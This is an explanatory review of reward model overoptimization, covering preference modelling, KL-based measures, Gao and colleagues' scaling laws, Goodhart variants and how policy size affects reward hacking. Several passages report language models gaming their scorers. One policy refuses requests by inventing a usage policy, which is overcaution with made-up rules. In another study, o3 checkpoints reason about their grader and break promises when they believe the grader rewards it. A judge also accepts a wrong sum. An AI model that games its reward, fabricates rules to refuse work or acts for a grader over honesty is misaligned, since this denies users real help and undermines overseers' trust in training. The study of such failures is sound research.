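# Overoptimization when policies are more capable than their reward models

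## What does it mean to overoptimize a reward model?

Reward model overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising the score a language model gets from a reward model while the quality of its answers levels off or falls. Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people are too slow and expensive to grade every answer that a training run produces. The reward model predicts how much people would like an answer, and developers adjust the language model until its answers earn high predictions. At first the answers usually get better as the score goes up. But the reward model makes errors, and training favors any answer that scores highly, including those the reward model overrates, so enough training leads to overoptimization.

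Overoptimization has occurred in a released product. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training from human feedback, describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model would validate nearly anything a user told it. The reward was based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version did well on offline benchmarks and users preferred it in A/B tests, though expert testers had said it felt off. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model scores well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimized model scores higher on new examples too, but the score is a flawed measure.

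The policy is the language model being trained. Much of the worry about overoptimization concerns policies that are more capable than whatever scores them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that using the previous generation of model to judge the next one is a natural way for AI development to proceed. The scorer then soon becomes weaker than the policy.

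### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the source of the standard recipe for training a language model with a reward model. OpenAI hired 40 contractors as labelers, whose judgments defined what counted as a good answer. The labelers first wrote example answers, which a language model learned to imitate. They then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored higher. This last step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so nothing corrected the reward model's errors during it.

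Rankings have to become numbers somehow, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a labeler preferring answer A to answer B for a prompt x depends on the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed preferences as probable as possible under the formula. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert derives the formula and notes that its predictions depend only on differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary, and researchers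 have to align two reward models' scales before comparing their scores.

The formula also assumes simpler preferences than people have. According to *Lecture 8* of the course, preferences change during labeling, depend on how the question is framed, are sometimes circular for complex material, and have many dimensions that the model reduces to one number. Some of a reward model's errors therefore come from representing preferences as a single score, and more data of the same kind would not fix them.

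A newer practice is to replace the dedicated reward model with a general language model, called the judge, that grades the answers. Kenton and colleagues ask their judge for a verdict eight times and use the share of favorable votes as the reward. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asks the judge whether a solution's final answer is correct and computes the reward from how strongly it favors "Yes" over "No". Like a reward model, a judge wrongly accepts some kinds of bad answers. When a policy earns reward through these errors rather than through better work, researchers call it reward hacking.

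### Standing in for the truth

Detecting overoptimization requires two scores for the same answers, the one that training raises and the one that people care about. Training already produces the first. The second is expensive to collect, because human preferences are noisy, the effects are often small, and the experimenter needs new measurements at many points during the run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people, and many later experiments do the same. The large model's score is called the gold reward. The policy trains against a separate proxy reward model, or simply the proxy, which in this design learns from labels that the gold model produces.

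For mathematics problems, a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer can serve as a simpler gold reward. Kenton and colleagues use such a program but keep it out of training so that the policy learns only from the judge. They acknowledge that this setup is artificial. If developers had reference answers for a real task, they would train on them directly instead of using a judge.

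A gold reward is still a substitute for what people want. Labelers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to match what they want, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design omits this second source of error. They also caution that reward models may resemble one another, so a proxy and a gold model could share mistakes that a person would catch. An answer checker avoids that problem, but it checks only the final answer.

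### Applying pressure, and measuring it

The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the experimenter keeps the one the proxy scores highest. A larger n optimizes harder against the proxy.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares each answer's reward with a prediction from a second learned network and limits how far any one update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network and compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt.

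*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a policy directly on the labelers' comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method still has an implicit reward. Up to a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, this reward is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. Training fits the implicit reward to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, so it too can be wrong about answers unlike those the labelers saw.

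To plot quality against pressure, researchers need a common axis, and they mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The unit of divergence is the nat when the logarithms are natural. A divergence of zero means the two policies behave identically. At 2.3 nats, a typical answer from the trained policy is about ten times as likely under that policy as under the starting policy. Many training recipes subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the policy near the region where the proxy is accurate.

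For best-of-n there is a standard formula that needs no measurement at all:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives about 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt, so best-of-n needs a lot of computation to move far from the starting policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Even if selection returns the good output every time, the resulting policy is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the starting policy, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below one, so that the same answer is rarely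 drawn twice. Long free-form answers usually meet this condition, but one-word answers often don't.

KL divergence is also a misleading measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n does for a similar effect on the scores. This is partly because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without changing either score.

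### Two measures of the damage

Studies of overoptimization report two different quantities, and a result in one does not translate directly into the other.

The proxy–gold gap is the score that the proxy gives a trained policy minus the score that the gold reward gives it. Gao and colleagues interpret it as the amount by which actual reward falls short of predicted reward, and therefore as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy. The measure works with graded scores and doesn't require classifying answers as right or wrong, but it depends on how the experimenter has aligned the two scales.

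When answers are plainly right or wrong, the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as correct. In one of Wang's runs, the policy was given a problem in which Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly found that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, which has nearly five times as many parameters as the policy, accepted the solution.

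The judge's false-positive rate can rise during training even though the judge never changes, because the policy's wrong answers change. To separate that rise from the judge's initial errors, Wang reports a "fooled fraction", which is the increase in the false-positive rate since the start of training divided by the largest increase possible. A judge that goes from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 60% has a fooled fraction of one half. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses the same name for how often the judge accepts a fixed worthless string, such as a lone opening brace, as the answer to 471 problems. Unlike Wang's measure, this one doesn't depend on a particular policy.

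Where the judge only accepts or rejects and the gold reward is 1 or 0, a little algebra connects the two measures. Let a be the share of the policy's answers that are right. Then:

proxy–gold gap = (1 − a) × (false-positive rate) − a × (share of right answers the judge rejects)

Suppose the judge never rejects a right answer. A policy that is right half the time and gets 30% of its wrong answers accepted has a gap of 15 percentage points. A policy that is right 90% of the time and gets 90% of its wrong answers accepted has a gap of only 9 points. The second policy looks much worse by its false-positive rate but better by its gap.

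### What "more capable than the reward model" can mean

The most common measure of a model's capability is its number of parameters. This number is easy to vary because model families come in several sizes, and it correlates loosely with other measures of capability.

Capability can also be measured by skill at the task itself. Kenton and colleagues checked that their judge was weaker in this sense by having it solve the problems, and it got about 66% of them right. The policy started slightly below that level and became more capable than the judge early in training. A much smaller model can be nearly as skilled as a larger one. One judge in Wang's experiments has 0.39 times the policy's parameters, yet it solves 58.5% of the test problems, compared with the policy's 61%. Solving problems is also a different skill from grading answers. Wang measures the capability gap by comparing the policy's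 accuracy at solving problems with the judge's ability to score right answers above wrong ones.

In the last and most direct sense, the policy can write errors that the evaluator does not detect. This can be true even when neither of the other senses applies. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy that earned high marks from a gold judge about fifteen times its size. The policy earned these marks by refusing the user's request, making up a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and adding an assessment that declared the refusal appropriate.

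Most experiments vary only one of these things, usually size. Their findings on whether larger policies overoptimize more are therefore about parameter count, and they apply to the other two senses only to the extent that those increase with size.

### Two opposed expectations

One argument is that a more capable policy will make overoptimization worse. Optimization is a search for high scores, and a stronger policy can search a wider range of answers, including arguments too intricate for a weaker evaluator to follow. A judge that cannot solve a problem has to rely on signs such as fluency and confidence, which a capable policy can supply whether or not the answer is right. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, lists the search pressure of powerful policies as one of three forces behind reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues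 write that the problem worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy.

A more capable policy may also overoptimize less. If it solves most problems, it earns most of its reward from correct answers and has less to gain from exploiting the proxy's errors. It also produces fewer wrong answers for training to reinforce. GRPO strengthens this effect because it scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, so a wrong answer that the judge accepts is reinforced less when most of the other answers are also accepted than when most are rejected. Gao and colleagues say it is expected that larger policies have less to gain from optimization against the same reward model.

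The two expectations concern different terms of the equation above. The first is that the false-positive rate rises with the policy's capability, and the second is that the share of wrong answers, 1 − a, falls. Both can be true of the same policy. The proxy–gold gap then widens if the false-positive rate rises by a larger factor than the share of wrong answers falls, and narrows if it rises by a smaller one.

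## How does true quality change as a policy is pushed against a fixed reward model?

In 2022 Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of what happens to a single policy as an experimenter optimizes it harder against a single proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell, and two constants were enough to describe each curve.

### The gold-model experiment

All the models in the experiment came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and the prompts were the general instructions used for InstructGPT. The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters, except in a brief comparison with a larger one, and had already learned to imitate human-written example answers.

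The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring answer was always labeled as better. The experimenters trained the proxies on 90% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and held out the rest to check the proxies' accuracy. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, or from 1/400 to 2.5 times the policy's size. The experimenters dropped two even smaller proxies that barely beat chance.

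They then optimized the policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with PPO, using a KL penalty only in a separate test of the penalty. Afterwards they shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold score of 1.25 therefore means 1.25 standard deviations better than the starting policy's average answer, according to the gold model.

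One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred samples, it was a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model makes mistakes too, since it scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the correct answer. Results for a single prompt vary erratically like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

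### Two fitted laws

The curves are simplest when plotted against the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. With R for the gold score, the fitted laws are:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n law, α is the initial rate at which quality improves, and β determines how quickly that rate falls.

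For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score is α − 2βd, which is zero at the peak, where d = α/(2β). Substituting this into the law gives a peak gold score of α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.) At twice the peak's d, which is four times its KL, the gold score under the law returns to zero and the policy is no better than when it started.

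For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It then takes longer to return to zero, which it does at e times the peak's d, or about 7.4 times the peak's KL. The law cannot be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried a version with a finite slope, but it extrapolated substantially worse.

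The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n law than for the reinforcement learning law. The best-of-n law was chosen using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it predicted the results well when the experiment was later extended to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The 2023 version of the paper explains that the reinforcement learning law was chosen after all the data had been seen. Its constants could still be fitted to the early part of each run and checked against the later part, but its form was not a prediction.

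*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement learning law on direct preference optimization and similar methods. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in a dataset. The law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning law did. The rise and fall therefore extends to other training methods, but these data don't show which formula describes it.

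Not every imperfect proxy makes true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so best-of-n never makes them worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The outcome depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the answers that optimization favors.

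### What a larger reward model buys

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. Under both methods, β fell as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning α hardly changed, so the benefit of a larger proxy came from the lower β.

To illustrate the effect of β with invented values, let α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5 (a KL of 6.25). If a larger proxy halves β to 0.1 with the same α, the peak score doubles to 2.5, when d = 5 (a KL of 25). The table shows both proxies as the number of samples grows.

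| Samples per prompt | KL (nats) | Gold score, β = 0.2 | Gold score, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 | 2.50 |

With 16 samples the two proxies are nearly equal, and the better one pulls ahead only under heavier optimization. A test of reward models under light optimization could therefore miss most of the difference between them. The table also shows that overoptimization by best-of-n is mild at any practical n. Going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 lowers the true quality of the weaker proxy's policy by only 0.09, and erasing its gains would take an impractical 200 billion samples.

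Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point, and the KL at which the gold score peaks grows exponentially with α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the law predicts a peak gold score of 1.36 at a KL of 7.4. Reducing β by a fifth, to 0.4, moves the peak to a KL of 20 and raises the score to 1.79. Small improvements in a reward model could therefore allow much longer training, but a small error in estimating β can also cause a large error in the predicted stopping point.

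The experiment probably underestimates overoptimization most for the largest proxies. Gao and colleagues note that a synthetic gold model gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate is likely to grow as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. The largest proxy was half the gold model's size and had the same architecture, so the two are especially likely to share mistakes.

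For a policy of fixed size, true quality peaks earlier and at a lower level when the reward model is smaller. This fits the worry about policies becoming more capable than their reward models, but it is weak evidence for it, because shrinking the reward model both widens the capability gap, measured in parameters, and makes the reward model less accurate. This experiment cannot separate the two effects.

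### More preference data

More comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and optimizing against them barely raised the gold score. Larger proxies improved faster above that threshold but did not need many fewer comparisons to reach it. According to the paper, this last result contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to the paper's setup.

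They also checked whether the proxies trained on small datasets had too little training. A reward model that performs at chance has a validation loss of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons took the same number of training steps as those four passes and reduced it to 0.655. The proxies therefore needed more preference data rather than more passes over the same data.

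The constants followed no clean trend as the amount of data changed. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later proposed a law to address this gap in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to best-of-n with 1,000 samples, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. If that is right, size matters mainly because it makes reward models more accurate.

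### Why KL cannot compare optimizers

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n does for a similar effect on the scores, so putting the two laws on one graph doesn't show which method overoptimizes sooner. Best-of-n only chooses among answers that the starting policy already writes, and its KL grows roughly with log n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and without a penalty KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If true quality peaks at 20 nats under PPO and at 6 nats under best-of-n, that doesn't mean PPO is safer.

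KL can mislead in the other direction too. A small, well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behavior substantially at very little KL.

The proxy score is a better common axis because both methods optimize it. The two sets of gold scores look much more alike when plotted against it. Even then, reinforcement learning has the larger proxy–gold gap early on, but it reaches a higher gold score at its peak.

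### Selection on noise

The laws describe the curve but don't explain it. To explain it, Gao and colleagues use Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens.

The mildest form of overoptimization is selection on noise, called regressional Goodhart. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus a random error Z that is independent of X. The answer with the highest proxy score is then usually there partly because it is good and partly because its error was lucky. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

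If X and Z are both normally distributed, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score x̂ is:

E[X | x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the share of the apparent gain that is real. If the error has the same variance as true quality, the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores 2 points above the mean on the proxy is, on average, only 1 point above the mean in true quality. If the error has three times the variance of true quality, a quarter of the gain is real.

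This loss is easy to correct for in a forecast. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian reasoning shows how far to discount the score. But discounting every score by the same fraction doesn't change which answer scores highest, so this improves the forecast without improving the answers.

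Under this formula, the gold score always rises with the proxy score, but more slowly. Noise of this kind can explain why a policy improves less than its proxy score suggests, but not why the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues therefore associate this noise with α. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret the difference between its slope and α as the loss to noise.

Noise does more damage when it is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not so rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers keeping only answers above some proxy score and then raising that threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and very large ones are sufficiently rare, true quality can keep rising without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, the answers that clear a very high threshold do so almost entirely because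 of their errors, and their average quality falls back to that of the starting policy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that when the errors have a heavy enough tail, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring cases.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found no clear signs of such tails. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, although the larger model's scores on random strings of text were ambiguous. This evidence is indirect because they could observe only the total score, not the error within it.

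If the reward model's errors are independent of answer quality, best-of-n cannot push the gold score below its starting value, whatever the distribution of the errors. Raising an answer's quality while holding its error fixed can only increase its chance of being selected, so selection never favors worse answers on average. The best-of-n law, however, does fall below zero, the starting value, once d exceeds α/β. If any policy ends up worse than it started, the reward model's errors must therefore depend on what the answer is like.

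### Answers unlike the training data

Reward models make such errors on answers unlike those they learned from. *Embedded Agency* calls this mechanism extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves outside the range where the proxy and the goal are correlated. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may learn that a longer answer is better at any length. A policy that follows the proxy then keeps adding text after the extra length has stopped helping. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

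As n grows, best-of-n quickly reaches answers that are rare in the reward model's training data. The 90,000 training comparisons contain at most 180,000 answers. With n = 1,000, the winner typically comes from about the top thousandth of what the policy writes for a prompt, and only about 180 of the training answers would rank that high. With n = 60,000, about three would rank high enough. The proxy therefore has almost no data on the answers it must rank. Reinforcement learning goes further, because it can raise the frequency of the kinds of answers that the starting policy would almost never write.

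*Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports this explanation theoretically by calculating how win rates change with KL for different patterns of proxy error. When the errors are among the highest-scoring answers, performance can look acceptable at small KL and then collapse as KL grows. A reward model's average accuracy on ordinary answers therefore poorly predicts how it will behave under strong optimization.

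Gao and colleagues expect that this mechanism is the main cause of the fall in gold scores and accounts for most of β. If so, β shrinks in larger proxies because they generalize better to unfamiliar answers. The curves are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not isolate the mechanism, and matching α and β to separate mechanisms remains an interpretation.

Length can also mislead a proxy when all the answers are familiar. If informative answers tend to be longer, the proxy learns to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no more informative. This is called causal Goodhart, and Gao and colleagues expected its effect on the curves to look much like that of noise.

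### Deliberate manipulation

In the cases described so far, training moves the policy toward outputs that the proxy overrates because those outputs score highly. A sufficiently capable policy might instead work out how it is being scored and produce such outputs deliberately. Gao and colleagues wrote that their models were not powerful enough for this adversarial form of Goodhart's law. They warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that were, and advised caution in extrapolating them.

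Some models can now reason about how they are scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On tests designed to bring out this behavior, two checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts.

The researchers tested whether beliefs about the grader also affect what a model does by training two copies of the same checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. For an earlier checkpoint, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the model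 had become more sensitive to the grader during training.

These experiments did not measure gold scores against KL, and doing what a policy believes its grader rewards is different from finding a flaw in a reward model. But they do remove the reason Gao and colleagues gave for setting manipulation aside. A smooth curve fitted to GPT-3-era policies holds only if the policy keeps finding errors in the same gradual way, and a policy that models its grader could find a large error suddenly.

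## Do larger policies overoptimize the same reward model more?

At the same KL divergence, a larger policy does not seem to overoptimize a reward model more than a smaller one does. But the most direct measurement covers only two policies, and in other experiments larger policies sometimes start to get worse sooner and sometimes hold up better. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments keep different things constant when they change the policy's size.

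### Two policies at the same KL

Gao and colleagues briefly compared their usual 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one. They optimized both against a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, using best-of-n and PPO, then repeated the PPO runs with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. Both policies are much larger than the first proxy. The second proxy is 2.5 times the size of the smaller policy and half the size of the larger one, so those runs compare a policy smaller than its reward model with one that is larger.

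The results were similar with both proxies. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues call this counterintuitive, because they had thought a larger policy might peak much earlier, as a policy does when the reward model is smaller.

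If a larger policy gains less than a smaller one but has the same gap between its proxy and gold gains, it gets less real improvement for each point of proxy score. In an invented example, the smaller policy's proxy score rises by 2.0 and its gold score by 1.2, while the larger policy's scores rise by 1.5 and 0.7. The gap is 0.8 in both cases, but 60% of the smaller policy's proxy gain is real, compared with 47% of the larger policy's.

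Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation that treats training as Bayesian inference. If training maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible policy is:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting policy π₀ as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. With β = 0.5, for example, if one answer scores one point more than another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. That factor depends only on the reward model and β, so the policy's size matters only through π₀. Both starting policies had learned to imitate the same human-written answers, and the larger one may just have imitated them more accurately. If the two priors are similar and the reward model multiplies them by the same factors, the trained policies should make similar errors.

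The experiment did not test this hypothesis. The formula describes training with a KL penalty, and these runs had none. Gao and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't matter in their setup, where a penalty acted much like stopping early. The formula also describes the best possible policy, which a real training run may not reach. A more capable policy could in principle get there faster, but the 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less in KL than the smaller one after the same number of steps.

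Two policies that differ in size by a factor of five are also weak evidence of a trend, and the paper lists this among its limitations. Its remark about contradictory findings inside OpenAI concerns preference data, although some later papers have treated it as a remark about policy size.

### Larger policies have less to gain

Later work at a much larger scale also found that larger policies gain less. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies of 9 billion to 200 billion parameters against a 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average improvement over three benchmarks, which cover mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

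Larger policies can gain less from training even when they are no larger than their reward model. The improvement shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, at least as many as any policy. It also shrank with the smaller reward model, which is larger than the smallest policy and much smaller than the largest. Larger policies usually start with higher benchmark scores, which leaves less room for improvement. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate rewards limit the benefits of training in general, but they did not measure how the proxy–gold gap changes with policy size.

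*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much policies of different sizes exploit the same judge. Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained to answer medical questions against GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak judge. Each question came with a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. The judge decided which items an answer satisfied, and the reward was the weighted share of items it credited. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) supplied the gold reward.

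Every 25 training steps, the experimenters took the rubric items that the judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. For policies of every size, this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. By this measure, the larger policies exploited the judge about as much as the smaller ones did.

The larger policies ended up with a smaller proxy–gold gap. All three policies earned similar final scores from the judge, but the larger ones earned higher scores from the panel. All three received false credits at the same rate, but the larger ones did more of the work properly. The comparison is slightly uneven because the largest policy trained for 400 steps and the smallest for 475.

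Among very small policies, the effect of size is inconsistent. Wang compared policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the larger one took longer to fool a 3-billion-parameter judge. Against a 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy was faster under one threshold for counting the judge as fooled and about as fast as the smaller policy under another.

### When the policy is its own reward model

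In direct preference optimization, smaller policies overoptimize more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports experiments with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on about 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They covered direct preference optimization and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of the penalty β.

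With the same settings, the smallest policy moved much further in KL than the others and showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The largest policy was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none under IPO. Many runs with a weak penalty reached their best win rate after only a quarter of the training data.

However, each of these policies is its own implicit reward model, so making the policy larger also makes the reward model larger. The benefit of size could come entirely from the reward model, since Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are harder to overoptimize.

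One measurement in the paper supports this reading. The length of a summary alone explained much more of its implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, so the small model seems to have learned a cruder measure of quality. But length was not the whole problem, since adding a length correction to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

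Policies trained this way can't search for a scorer's errors, which is the usual worry, because they never submit new answers to a scorer during training. They can still go wrong because the comparisons don't cover most possible answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One labeler prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares either with C. The loss is then lowest when the probabilities of A and B have changed by the same factor. A policy that gives A and B half the time each can meet that condition, but so can one that almost always gives C. More training can therefore make answers like C more likely without any feedback on whether they are good.

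This experiment therefore can't show whether a more capable policy is better at exploiting a given reward model.

### Agents with hand-written rewards

The clearest cases of more capable policies doing worse come from agents that are not language models. Experiments from 2022, which Gao and colleagues cite as examples of abrupt transitions, used four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose management and the Atari game Riverraid. Each environment had a true reward and at least one flawed version that a designer might plausibly have written, with nine flawed versions in all.

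The experimenters varied the agents' capability by changing the size of their neural networks, how precisely they could choose actions, the noise in their observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly once capability passed a threshold.

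In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car that was merging onto a highway. The true reward was based on average commute time, and the proxy on average speed. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the cars on the highway kept moving fast. There were enough of them to raise the average speed, even though the stopped car never reached its destination.

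An abrupt change like this is worse for developers than a gradual one, because tests on slightly weaker agents give no warning of it.

### A reasoning judge that fails sooner

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested language models again in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, using a creative writing task and more policy sizes than Gao and colleagues had. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had received more votes. The gold judge then labeled roughly 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and they trained smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on these labels. All the models came from the Qwen3 family.

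Each smaller judge came in two versions. The answer-only version gives its verdict immediately and was trained to imitate correct verdicts. The reasoning version writes out its reasoning first and was trained with GRPO. Any difference between them could come from the written reasoning or from the training method.

Policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters were then trained with an online form of direct preference optimization. At each step the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the judge chose between them, and the policy learned from the choice. Unlike ordinary direct preference optimization, this method uses a separate judge, which the policy can learn to exploit, and keeps generating new stories for the judge to compare.

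The gold judge compared stories from different points in training, and the experimenters converted its choices into Elo ratings. The gold judge should prefer the higher-rated policy's story about 64% of the time when the ratings differ by 100 points, and about 91% of the time when they differ by 400. Most runs lasted about 460 steps.

When a 4-billion-parameter (4B) reasoning judge supplied the preferences, larger policies peaked earlier. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of training, the 4B policy near step 320, and the 8B policy near step 130. The 8B policy still reached the highest peak of the four, so a developer who stopped each run at its peak would have preferred it.

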